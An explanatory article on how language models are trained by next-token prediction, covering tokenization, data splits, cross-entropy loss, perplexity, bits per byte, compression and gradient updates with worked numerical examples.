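# Next-token prediction as a training objective

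## What a language model is trained to do

Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, get most of their abilities from next-token prediction. Developers run a neural network over an enormous quantity of text and adjust the network to give more probability to whatever comes next at each point. This exercise, repeated trillions of times, takes most of the computing used to build the model.

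The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that takes a stretch of text and returns a probability for each word that might follow. In its example, a model given "So long and thanks for" might assign a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", and very little to "of" or "wasn't". The model outputs only these probabilities. People now also use "language model" loosely for any chat assistant, which is the same kind of system after some further training, run in a loop to produce text.

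### Tokens, context and weights

The example above uses whole words, but real models use tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. Before training starts, developers fix the model's vocabulary, which is the list of tokens it can handle. A program called a tokenizer then cuts every text into tokens from that list. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) gives the usual vocabulary size as 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. Some vocabularies are now much larger. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) describes a family of six open models, and all but the smallest use 250,624 tokens. Because the vocabulary includes pieces as short as single letters, the tokenizer can spell out words coined after the developers fixed the list.

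In English a token is usually about a word, but other languages need more tokens per word. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens in a German example of 12 words. *Agaram 2.5B* (Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane, 2026), a report on a model built for Tamil, finds that the tokenizer of Qwen2.5, an existing open model, averages 9.44 tokens per Tamil word and 1.35 per English word in the paper's samples. Agaram's own tokenizer averages 1.55 per Tamil word. The difference matters because nearly every quantity in this field is a count of tokens or an average over them. A model with room for a fixed number of tokens holds far less Tamil text with Qwen2.5's tokenizer than with Agaram's, and average scores per token are not directly comparable between models with different vocabularies.

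The context is the sequence of tokens the model receives before it predicts the next one. Developers choose its maximum length. The K2 Team used sequences of 8,192 tokens for most of the training, then raised the limit in steps to about 512,000.

Everything else that affects the prediction is in the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. (Textbooks separate "weights" from "biases" and call the two together "parameters"; here "weights" covers both.) The largest K2-Horizon model has about 379 billion weights. They start as random numbers, so an untrained network's probabilities have nothing to do with language. Training changes only the weights, while the vocabulary and the network's structure stay as the developers set them.

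To turn a context into probabilities, the network first uses each token's number in the vocabulary to look up its embedding, a list of values that is part of the network's weights. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, 61 of them in the largest K2-Horizon model. Each layer uses its own weights to multiply and combine the values it receives. In the transformer, now the standard design, the calculation at each position can draw on the positions before it. After the last layer, the network computes one score for every entry in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. K2-Horizon produces 250,624 probabilities at every position in the text, so most of them must be tiny.

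### How a text supplies its own exercises

If each word and numeral counts as one token, the sentence "The square root of 4 is 2", from Jurafsky and Martin, has seven tokens. A language model can train on six predictions from it, one for each token after the first.

| Context | Token that comes next |
|---|---|
| The | square |
| The square | root |
| The square root | of |
| The square root of | 4 |
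| The square root of 4 | is |
| The square root of 4 is | 2 |

The training text already contains the correct answers, so nobody has to label it. Raschka explains in an online explainer that the software takes a chunk of tokens and a copy shifted by one place, then uses the first as the input and the second as the targets, so five tokens give four training examples. Researchers call this self-supervised learning. It is a large part of why the method can use trillions of tokens, far more than people could label by hand.

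The sentence "The square root of 4 is 2" gives a language model six next words to predict, and some are much more predictable than others. After "The", even an excellent predictor can do little more than spread its probability over thousands of nouns and adjectives. After "The square root of", "4" is one of many plausible numbers. After "The square root of 4 is", "2" is the clear answer, and a network that gives it a high probability must have something in its weights that produces it, whether a memory of this sentence or a more general way of getting from 4 to 2. Training rewards the high probability in either case.

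The training objective does not distinguish true text from false, because the target is whatever the writer wrote. In one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, the words that follow "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is" supply a fact about Virginia Woolf. In another, "The professor said that" is followed by "he", and a model trained on enough sentences like this can come to associate professors with men. Raschka notes that the procedure supplies no direct labels for factual correctness or helpfulness.

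During training, the network works on all six exercises at once. The software has the complete sentence, but a mask in the network blocks each position from using anything to its right. The calculation at "is" can use "The square root of 4 is" but not "2". One pass over 8,192 tokens therefore yields roughly 8,000 scored predictions.

In work published in 1951, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, studied how much information English carries by having people guess a text letter by letter and telling them the right letter whenever they missed. Jurafsky and Martin present the training of a language model as the same game, with a network as the player and a change to its weights as the correction. Unlike Shannon's players, who were either right or wrong at each step, the network assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. If the next word is "all" and the network ranked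 it first with a probability of 0.44, training still raises that probability because it is below 1. The loss calculation turns the shortfall into a number.

### Three sets of text

Developers hold back some of their text from training, because a model's score on its own training text is a poor guide to its quality. The University of Edinburgh course notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* illustrate this with simple curve-fitting. If one model contains another as a special case, the more flexible one can always fit the training data at least as well, even when those data are random noise. The most complicated model therefore nearly always gets the best training score, so that score is little help in predicting how well the model will do on new data.

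The usual remedy is to divide the text into three sets. Developers use the model's predictions on the training set to update its weights. They never use the validation set, also called the development set, to update the weights, but they may use it to decide how large a network to build, how big each adjustment should be, when to stop training, or which checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights at one moment of training) to keep. They use the test set only for a final measurement after making all these choices. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, advise running a model on the test set once, or at most a very few times.

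Developers should not use the same held-out set to choose a model and to measure its final performance, because choosing is a weak kind of fitting. If a developer compares fifty variants on the same text and keeps the best, that variant's score is partly due to luck and probably overstates how well it will do on other text. The Edinburgh notes give an example from Kaggle, a site that hosts prediction competitions. Kaggle shows competitors a public ranking based on one test set and decides the final ranking on a second. One competitor, Greg Park, knew this danger well but still reached second place on the public ranking through small revisions, and the effect of repeatedly checking his score added up. In the final ranking, he fell below one of the baselines that anyone could have used.

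Kumaresan and colleagues separated validation from test results with unusual care, though on tasks rather than on next-token loss. Their finished model picked the expected tool on all 25 prompts in one collection, but they report having used that collection while selecting checkpoints, so the perfect score is a validation result. A separate comparison was much closer to a real test. They withheld 100 human-written prompts and fixed their choice of final model before generating any replies. Another language model, acting as judge, preferred the new model to its predecessor by a net 30 points.

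The split between training and validation data can be very simple. *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026) assigned the first 95% of the documents in a public collection of web text to training and the rest to validation. It used the validation data both to estimate the loss and to pick the checkpoint with the lowest loss. This is legitimate, but the chosen checkpoint's loss is then due in small part to the luck described above.

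Validation text can also influence the weights indirectly. *OPUS* (2026) presents a method that uses a validation set to guide the selection of training data during the run. The training and validation sets do not overlap, and the method never uses validation samples in weight updates. But a different validation set could have led to different training text, and so to different weights.

This all depends on keeping the training and test sets separate. If a test sentence is also in the training set, the model will give it an artificially high probability, a problem that Jurafsky and Martin call data contamination. With trillions of tokens from the web, copies turn up in unexpected places, which is one reason Kumaresan and colleagues kept an inventory of every document used in their model's base training. The held-out text must also resemble the text that the developers care about. They can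 learn little about performance on chemistry lectures from a test set of newspaper articles, or about general performance from a test set by a single author.

### A common phrase, corrected

Training adjusts a language model's weights to minimise average loss on the training data. Loss is a score that is higher the less probability the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. A held-out test set is used only to measure loss on text the model wasn't trained on. Short accounts of language models often wrongly describe them as having "weights tuned to minimise average loss on a held-out test set".

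Developers update the model's weights using only the training set. They also run the model on held-out text and record the average loss, but they don't update the weights from it. If they did, the held-out text would become training text, and its loss would no longer measure how well the model predicts unfamiliar text.

Calling the held-out text a "test set" is usually wrong as well. *Manacá-1B* (2026) measured the loss of a Brazilian Portuguese model on a held-out split every 1,000 steps. If developers stop training when that loss stops falling, they have used the split to make a choice, which makes it a validation set. A test set has to be different text that wasn't used for such choices.

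The aim of training is low loss on new text of the same kind as the training text, whose tokens are already known. The University of Edinburgh notes call the expected loss on a random future example the generalization error. Nobody can calculate it directly, but a test set gives an estimate. That estimate is unbiased only if the test examples come from the same source as the future ones, which the notes call "a big assumption, which is usually wrong", because the world changes.

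Developers also tune on held-out text in a loose sense. When they train several variants and keep the one with the lowest validation loss, they fit that choice to the validation set. But they make only a handful of these choices, whereas training directly adjusts billions of weights using the training text alone.

Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss on the training set. Developers also measure the loss on held-out text to check whether it is falling on new text of the same kind.

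### From random weights to release

Training begins with base training, which most developers call pretraining. The K2 Team trained its largest K2-Horizon model from untrained weights by next-token prediction on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing, then continued with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. The team calls this second step mid-training, a term that has no standard definition, according to *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025). A model trained only by next-token prediction on existing text is a base model. In post-training, developers train the base model further on example answers, or by reward, where a person or a program scores the model's outputs and training favours those that score well. They then release the model, and its weights are normally fixed from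 then on.

Developers draw the lines between these stages in different places. Krishnamurthy counts two stages of training, while Jurafsky and Martin count four. The disclosure criteria reproduced in *What Carries Forward?* (2026) allow for this by counting any identifiable step that substantively changes the model as a stage. The stages also overlap in content. The "existing text" can be synthetic, as are about 10 trillion of the tokens in K2-Horizon's pretraining data, and the model's mid-training data already include records of software agents at work. Training on example answers is still next-token prediction, but only the answer's tokens count towards the loss.

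After release, a user's question changes the model's context but not its weights. The next conversation therefore starts from the same weights, without any information from the previous one.

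## Calculating the loss of a prediction

### From scores to probabilities

The network's score for each token in the vocabulary, called a logit, can be any number, positive or negative. To turn the logits into probabilities, the software applies a function called softmax. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit, which makes every result positive, and then divides each result by the sum of them all, which makes them add up to 1. For the token with logit $z_i$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the probability is

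$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{V} e^{z_j}}$$

The blog post *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 20* (Thomas, 2025) has an example with a vocabulary of three tokens. Softmax turns their logits of 10.3, 7.6 and 9.9 into probabilities of 0.5755, 0.0387 and 0.3858. Only the differences between logits matter, because adding the same amount to all of them multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by the same factor. The first logit is 0.4 above the third, so the first token is $e^{0.4}$, or about 1.49, times as likely as the third. Before rounding, softmax never produces a probability of exactly 0, however low the logit.

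### The loss of one token

Suppose the text continues with the second of those three tokens, to which the model gave a probability of 0.0387. The loss for this prediction is minus the logarithm of that probability:

$$-\ln 0.0387 = 3.25$$

If the model had given the token a probability of 1, the loss would be 0. As the probability approaches 0, the loss grows without limit. The calculation doesn't use the other two probabilities. Thomas explains that it doesn't need to, because softmax makes all the probabilities add up to 1, so raising the probability of the actual token lowers the combined probability of the others.

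A simpler penalty would be 1 minus the probability, which is also 0 for a perfect prediction. Thomas points out that this treats a fall from 0.999 to 0.5 as just as bad as a fall from 0.5 to 0.001, although an outcome with a one-in-a-thousand chance is far more surprising than a coin landing heads. With the logarithm, the losses at those three probabilities are about 0.001, 0.69 and 6.9. Logarithms also turn multiplication into addition. Rolling a three on a die has a probability of 1/6 and a loss of 1.79, while rolling two threes in a row has a probability of 1/36 and double the loss, 3.58. In *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026) call minus the logarithm of an outcome's probability its surprisal. They note that only logarithms combine this additivity with two other natural properties: rarer events carry more information, and small changes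 in probability make small changes in surprisal.

The unit of the loss depends on the base of the logarithm. Natural logarithms (base e) give a loss in nats, the unit most training software uses. Base-2 logarithms give a loss in bits, and each extra bit means the model gave the actual next token half as much probability. Dividing a loss in nats by ln 2, about 0.693, converts it to bits.

### A four-token text

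Suppose a model's context is the opening of a story about a musician, and the story continues "He plays the cello". The tokenizer splits this continuation into four tokens, one per word, and the model assigns them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.01.

| Token | Probability | Loss in nats | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| He | 0.5 | 0.693 | 1.000 |
| plays | 0.25 | 1.386 | 2.000 |
| the | 0.8 | 0.223 | 0.322 |
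| cello | 0.01 | 4.605 | 6.644 |
| **Average** | | **1.727** | **2.491** |

The average, 1.727 nats or 2.49 bits per token, is the model's cross-entropy loss on this text. During training, the software takes the same average over every token in a batch of many sequences.

Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is e raised to the average loss in nats. Here it is $e^{1.727}$, or 5.62. The loss is the same as if the model had assigned equal probability to 5.62 options at every position, though it actually gave "the" a probability close to 1 and "cello" a low one. Because perplexity is exponential in the loss, reducing the loss by 0.1 nats lowers perplexity by about 10%, whatever its starting value.

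The loss of an untrained model is a useful baseline. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. A network that spreads its probability evenly over all of them has a loss of ln 50,257, or 10.8 nats, on any text, and a perplexity of 50,257. A network with random starting weights usually starts close to this loss, so a very different loss at the start of training is often a sign of a bug. A model can also do worse than the baseline if it puts most of its probability on the wrong tokens.

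### The probability of a whole text

Multiplying the four probabilities in the cello example gives 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.001. This is the probability the model gives to the whole continuation. "He" has to come next, then "plays" has to follow "He", and so on, and the chain rule of probability combines these steps by multiplication:

$$p(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n) = p(x_1)\, p(x_2 \mid x_1) \cdots p(x_n \mid x_1, \dots, x_{n-1})$$

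The vertical bar means "given". The rule is exact. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that next-token probabilities determine the probability of every possible document, and vice versa.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the four losses add up to −ln 0.001, or 6.908 nats. In general, the average loss is minus the logarithm of the text's probability, divided by the number of tokens:

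$$L = -\frac{1}{n} \ln p(x_1, \dots, x_n)$$

The number of tokens in the training text is fixed, and the logarithm of a probability rises with the probability. The weights with the lowest average loss are therefore the ones that give the training text the highest probability. Next-token training is thus a case of what statisticians call maximum likelihood.

Small differences in average loss become large differences in the probability of a long text. If one model's loss on a 1,000-token document is 0.01 nats per token lower than another's, its total loss is 10 nats lower, so it assigns the document about 22,000 times as much probability.

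Predicting a document token by token and predicting it as a whole can define the same probabilities but require different amounts of computation. Cao and Vempala give the example of a text that begins "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". A program that produces the whole document at once can pick two random primes, multiply them and put the product in the opening words. A next-token predictor receives the product first and has to factor it. A model of a given size will fail once the numbers are large enough, even though the first program can still produce such texts easily.

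### Comparing models with different tokenizers

Suppose a second model also gives "He plays the cello" a probability of 0.001, but its tokenizer splits the text into eight tokens instead of four. The two models predict the text equally well, and each has a total loss of 6.908 nats. But averaging over eight tokens gives the second model a loss of 0.863 nats per token and a perplexity of 2.37, which is less than half the first model's perplexity.

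*Apples to Apples?* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a model is trained on one language and tested on another with a different script. The tokenizer breaks the unfamiliar script into very small units, and the longer sequence artificially lowers the text's perplexity even though the model doesn't know the language. *Objective vs. Search* (2026) describes the same problem as a bias against tokenizers that produce shorter sequences.

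The usual remedy is to divide the total loss by a quantity that the tokenizer can't change. Computers normally store text in a format called UTF-8, which uses one byte for an English letter or a space. "He plays the cello" takes 18 bytes. The model's total loss is 9.97 bits, so it scores 9.97 / 18, or 0.554 bits per byte. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion from an average loss per token:

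$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{number of tokens}}{\text{number of bytes}} \times \frac{\text{average loss in nats}}{\ln 2}$$

The four-token and eight-token models now both score 0.554 bits per byte. *zip2zip* (2025) uses byte-level perplexity for the same purpose. It equals 2 raised to the number of bits per byte, which is 1.47 here.

Bits per byte depends on how many tokens the tokenizer produces per byte and how many bits the model needs per token. Many papers describe the score as independent of the tokenizer, but *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) lists this as a myth and observes that untrained models with different tokenizers get different scores. An untrained model whose vocabulary is the 256 possible bytes needs 8 bits per byte. One with GPT-2's vocabulary needs 15.6 bits per token, which is only 3.9 bits per byte if its tokens average four bytes each.

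An untrained model whose vocabulary is full of common English words and word fragments gives ordinary English more probability than an untrained model whose vocabulary lacks them, so the tokenizer already contains some information about the language. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) treats each score as belonging to a model and tokenizer together, which seems right. Bits per byte can still show which combination predicts a given text better, but not how much of the result is due to the network.

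Loss per byte is also a poor way to compare languages. A Tamil character takes three bytes in UTF-8 and an English letter takes one, so the same amount of information per character gives a third of the loss per byte in Tamil.

### Why the lowest possible loss is above zero

A loss of zero would require the model to give every actual token a probability of 1. It can't do this on unfamiliar text, because the context usually leaves several continuations open. Imagine a body of text in which "a cup of" always comes before either "tea" or "coffee", with "tea" following 70% of the time and "coffee" 30%. A model that gives "tea" a probability $q$ has a loss of $-\ln q$ in 70% of cases and $-\ln(1-q)$ in the other 30%, so its average is

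$$-0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln (1-q)$$

| Probability of "tea" | Probability of "coffee" | Average loss in nats | Excess over the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.082 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.765 | 0.154 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.389 | 0.778 |

The average loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the true frequencies. Raising the probability of "tea" from 0.7 to 0.9 reduces the loss whenever "tea" comes next, but it nearly doubles the loss on "coffee", from 1.20 to 2.30, and the average loss is higher than if the model gave each word a probability of 0.5. A model that put all its probability on "tea" would have an infinite loss the first time "coffee" appeared. If they had to name a single word, the last three models in the table would all be right 70% of the time, so they have the same accuracy even though their losses differ.

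The general formula for the average is the cross-entropy between the true frequencies $p$ and the model's probabilities $q$, summed over every token $x$ in the vocabulary:

$$H(p, q) = -\sum_x p(x) \ln q(x)$$

At a single position in a text, only one token came next. Its frequency counts as 1 and every other token's as 0, so the sum reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. This is why the one-token loss is called cross-entropy. Training treats "mat" as the only right continuation of "the fat cat sat on the", which Thomas remarks may seem odd, since "lap" or "dog" would also do. In practice, other sentences in the training text supply the other continuations, and their effects on the weights roughly average out to the right proportions.

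Adding and subtracting the same term splits the cross-entropy into two parts:

$$H(p, q) = \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x) \ln p(x)}_{\text{entropy } H(p)} + \underbrace{\sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{\text{KL divergence}}$$

Entropy measures how uncertain the next token is for someone who knows the true frequencies. It is 0.611 nats in the example, and the model does not affect it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the extra loss due to the difference between the model's probabilities and the true frequencies. The table's last column shows it.

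The KL divergence can't be negative. For any positive number $t$, $\ln t$ is at most $t - 1$, and the two are equal only when $t = 1$. Applying this to each ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ gives

$$\sum_x p(x) \ln \frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \le \sum_x p(x)\left(\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} - 1\right) = \sum_x q(x) - \sum_x p(x) = 0$$

If some $p(x)$ is 0, the sums omit that token, which can only lower the total on the right. The left-hand side is minus the KL divergence, so the divergence is at least 0, and it is 0 only when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies.

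Training can't change the text's entropy, so every reduction in expected loss is a reduction in KL divergence, averaged over contexts. Zhang (2025) proves in *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* that as this average approaches zero, the average uncertainty in the model's predictions approaches the average uncertainty in the text. A well-trained model therefore learns how spread out its probabilities should be as well as which token is most likely. The proof assumes that some setting of the weights could match the text's true probabilities exactly, which nobody can confirm for a real network and language.

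"True frequencies" are an idealisation for real text. Almost every long context in a training set occurs once, with a single continuation, so the frequencies can't be estimated by counting. A large enough network could push its training loss towards zero by memorising those continuations, so the floor applies to the loss on new text from the same source.

### Loss as the length of a code

The loss in bits also measures the size of a compressed file. A good code uses short sequences of binary digits for common items and longer ones for rare items, as Morse code does with dots and dashes. The ideal length for an item with probability $p$ is $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is the same formula as the loss. The entropy is the shortest average length any code can achieve, and the KL divergence is the average number of extra bits a code uses when it is built on the wrong probabilities.

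A method called arithmetic coding gets very close to the ideal length. For the cello text, it starts with the line from 0 to 1 and divides it among all the tokens in the vocabulary in proportion to the model's probabilities. "He" gets a segment of length 0.5. The program divides that segment in the same way for the next token, and "plays" gets a quarter of it, or 0.125. The segment has a length of 0.1 after "the" and 0.001 after "cello". The program then stores a binary number that falls inside the last segment. The ideal length is 9.97 bits, and *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) gives an upper bound of 11 bits for a real code. The original text takes 18 bytes, or 144 bits.

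To recover the text, a second program runs the same model, divides the line the same way and checks which segment contains the number. That gives "He", which becomes the context for the next division. *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (2026) notes that this works only if the model, the tokenizer and the coding settings are identical at both ends.

Shannon's guessing experiments used the same idea. *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* describes a subject who guessed 89 of the 129 characters in a short passage. The errors came mostly at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations were possible. Shannon then wrote a "reduced text" with a dash for every correct guess and the real letter for every wrong one. The reduced text contains as much information as the original, because an identical twin who guessed in exactly the same way could use it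 to restore the passage. A modern compressor gets identical guesses by running the same model twice, once to compress the text and once to restore it.

In another version, the subject kept guessing until the answer was right. In one passage, the subject guessed 79 of 102 characters on the first try. Shannon used the numbers of guesses to calculate upper and lower limits on the entropy of English. With about 100 preceding characters known, he estimated it at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, in an alphabet of 26 letters and a space. If all 27 characters were equally likely, the entropy would be 4.75 bits per character, so context removes most of the uncertainty.

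These limits rest on very little data. Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii report in *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (2019) that Shannon's only subject was his wife, who supplied 100 observations at each context length. They repeated the experiment online with 683 people and collected 172,954 predictions. The lowest upper limit they measured directly was 1.41 bits per character, and they estimated 1.22 by extrapolating to unlimited context. Their subjects were anonymous, though, and could have looked up the sentences.

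Guessing also shows only the order in which a person ranks the letters. In *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, Cover and King (1978) had people bet on the next character instead, with odds that multiplied the stake on the correct character by 27. The growth of a player's capital depends on the fraction bet on each character that came next. Their entropy estimate is the average of minus the base-2 logarithm of that fraction, which is a language model's loss with a person's bets in place of softmax probabilities. Ren and colleagues list the results as 1.29 to 1.90 bits per character for twelve players in one experiment, and 1.26 and 1.30 for two players in another.

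*Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) extended the measurement to far longer contexts by running four language models on English web text. With 100 characters of context, the code lengths fell within Shannon's limits. They kept falling slowly out to about 10,000 characters, although Shannon had thought the entropy levelled off at around 100. For poems, the code lengths were longer and did seem to level off. The minimum loss therefore depends on the kind of text and on how much context the model has. Because the KL divergence is never negative, a model's average loss on fresh text gives only an upper limit on the entropy, and nobody knows how far below it the true value lies.

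Delétang and colleagues measured how well language models compress data other than text. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model trained mainly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size and recorded speech to 16.4%. PNG, a format designed for images, reached 58.5%, and FLAC, a format designed for audio, reached 30.3%. Chinchilla's weights stayed fixed, so any adaptation to the new material had to come from the context. A much smaller network trained only on Wikipedia text compressed Wikipedia to 17.0% but more than doubled the size of the images.

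These figures leave out the size of the model, which the recipient also needs. Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion weights compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size. Including the 14 gigabytes of weights raises that to 1,409%, about fourteen times the size of the original file. This makes the method impractical for saving disk space on one file, but the figure without the weights is still the relevant measure of prediction because it is the loss expressed in another unit.

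Tan and colleagues use it this way for 80 base models on text published around July 2026. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte, so a compression rate of 10% means 0.8 bits per byte. Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model, had the lowest overall rate in their main results, 6.00%, or 0.48 bits per byte. Its 0.73 bits per byte on English fiction is well below Shannon's upper limit of 1.3 bits per character, but the comparison is rough because the model had far more context and had to predict capitals and punctuation.

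### What the average hides

Gemma-4-31B needed 0.73 bits per byte for fiction but only 0.25 for C++ code, so adding code to the test text would lower its average without any change to the model. Models with the same average can also have different strengths. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo-3-32B both compress fourteen kinds of text to an average of 6.79% of the original size. Llama does better on non-English encyclopedia articles (7.45% against OLMo's 9.24%), while OLMo does better on scientific papers and Python code.

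The loss on individual tokens varies much more. In the cello example, a single token accounts for two thirds of the total loss. Scheibner and colleagues found that as contexts get longer, a growing share of tokens become almost perfectly predictable, while others still have a very high loss. About half of the fall in average uncertainty came from the growing share of near-certain tokens, and the other half from a small improvement across the rest. A single average doesn't distinguish these two effects, and on a short text it also varies by chance.

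Every token has the same weight in the average, regardless of its importance. For example, a medical note of 1,000 tokens might contain one token that gives the dose of a drug and 999 tokens of routine wording. If a change to the model raises the probability of each routine token from 0.80 to 0.81 and lowers the probability of the correct dose from 0.9 to 0.01, the total loss on the routine tokens falls by 12.4 nats and the loss on the dose rises by 4.5 nats. The average loss, which training minimises, therefore falls by about 0.008 nats.

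## Adjusting the weights

Training lowers the average loss by making a very large number of small changes to the weights. In each step, the software takes some text from the training set, calculates the loss of the network's predictions, and works out how a small change in each weight would affect that loss. It then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

### One training step

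The text for one step is a batch, usually many sequences that the software picks at random. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) used batches of half a million tokens for a network of only 130 million weights. That is about as much text as 60 sequences of 8,192 tokens.

During training, the network predicts every position in parallel, and the context at each position is always the real text. Suppose the batch contains "He plays the cello", and after "He" the network gives "was" more probability than "plays". Its prediction for the following word still uses "He plays" as context. Researchers call this teacher forcing. A finished model instead generates text by continuing from its own output.

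The software averages the losses over the batch and calculates the gradient of that average, which is a list with one slope for each weight. The slope is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight rises. The simplest update moves every weight against its slope:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $\nabla L$ for the gradient, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a small number the developers choose. With a learning rate of 0.001, a weight with a slope of 3 goes down by 0.003. This method is called gradient descent, or stochastic gradient descent (SGD) when the batches are random. Krishnamurthy reproduces the step from nanoGPT, a small open training program, where it takes four lines of code. One line makes the predictions and calculates the loss, and the other three clear the old gradient, calculate the new one and update the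 weights.

### The gradient on the scores

The gradient calculation starts from the scores (logits) at the network's output. If $c$ is the token that actually came next, the loss of one prediction is

$$L = -\ln \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} = -z_c + \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The slope of the last term with respect to $z_i$ is $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is the probability $p_i$. The term $-z_c$ adds a slope of −1, but only for the correct token. The gradient is therefore

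$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} p_i - 1 & \text{for the correct token} \\ p_i & \text{for every other token} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the second token is correct. The table shows the effect of subtracting the gradient from the scores with a step size of 1.

| Token | Score | Probability | Gradient | New score | New probability |
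|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.665 | 0.665 | 1.335 | 0.362 |
| Second (correct) | 1 | 0.245 | −0.755 | 1.755 | 0.551 |
| Third | 0 | 0.090 | 0.090 | −0.090 | 0.087 |

The loss falls from 1.41 to 0.60. The entries of the gradient add up to 0, so the correct token's score rises by as much as the other scores fall in total. Among the wrong tokens, the most probable one has the largest drop in score. If the slopes had stayed constant during the step, the loss would have fallen by 1.02 instead of 0.81. The slopes are accurate only close to the starting point, so training takes many small steps.

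Each entry of this gradient lies between −1 and 1, although the loss has no upper limit. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6 and the gradient on that token's score is −0.99. At a probability of 0.0001, the loss doubles to 9.2, but the gradient is still only −0.9999.

### Backpropagation

Training can change the scores only by changing the weights that produce them. Backpropagation finds the slope of the loss with respect to each weight by applying the chain rule of calculus backwards from the output.

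Suppose the layers of a tiny network turn a context into two values, 1 and 2. Each token has a pair of output weights: (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−2, 1). Multiplying each pair by the two values and adding the products gives the scores in the table, 2, 1 and 0. The slope for an output weight is the gradient on its score times the value the weight multiplies. For the correct token, the slopes are −0.755 × 1 = −0.755 and −0.755 × 2 = −1.51, both negative, so an update raises both weights.

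The same gradient also gives a slope for each of the two values, by way of the output weights:

- First value: 0 × 0.665 + 1 × (−0.755) + (−2) × 0.090 = −0.935
- Second value: 1 × 0.665 + 0 × (−0.755) + 1 × 0.090 = 0.755

The loss would fall if the first value were higher and the second lower. The software uses these two slopes to find the slopes for the weights in the layer below, and so on down to the embeddings. Because each position in a transformer can use information from earlier ones, the loss on "cello" also produces slopes for the calculations at "He" and "plays". Training can therefore make an early position calculate something that helps only with later predictions.

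One backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as making the predictions. Changing one weight at a time and measuring the effect on the loss would take 379 billion runs for the largest K2-Horizon model.

### One update, many contexts

All contexts share the same weights, so an update based on one context changes the predictions in others. In the tiny network, a step on the output weights alone with a learning rate of 0.1 reduces the loss from 1.41 to 0.95. In another context, the layers produce the values 2 and 1, which give scores of 1, 2 and −3. The first token is correct in this context, and the same update raises the loss from 1.32 to 1.76.

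An update for one context also changes the scores for another, by an amount that depends on how similar the two contexts' values are. If the first context has the values 1 and 2 and the second has 2 and 1, multiplying them in pairs and adding gives 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4. If the second context instead has the values 2 and −1, the result is 0, and the update leaves its scores unchanged. When two contexts in a batch conflict, averaging their losses produces a compromise. Updates to the lower layers can also make the two contexts' values less alike, so that the network can treat them differently.

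Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, derive a similar rule for real transformers. One part of the influence between two predictions comes directly through the output weights, as above. Another part passes through the lower layers and can link tokens that have little direct overlap. They tested the rule on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights, using the predicted influence to match English exam questions with the same questions in Chinese, French, Korean and Spanish. The direct part alone found the match 48.8% of the time and both parts found it 62.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for random choice. This suggests that learning from a sentence in one language can change a model's predictions in another.

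### Batch noise and the learning rate

A batch is a small sample of the training set, so its gradient differs from the gradient over the whole set. In the earlier text, "tea" follows "a cup of" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30%. A model that gives "tea" a probability of 0.7 has the lowest possible loss, but the gradient on the score of "tea" is still −0.3 whenever "tea" comes next and 0.7 whenever "coffee" does. These gradients average to zero over the whole text, but not over most batches. With one such example in the batch, the update changes the score by 0.3 or 0.7 times the learning rate. With 100 examples, the average gradient is typically within about 0.05 of zero.

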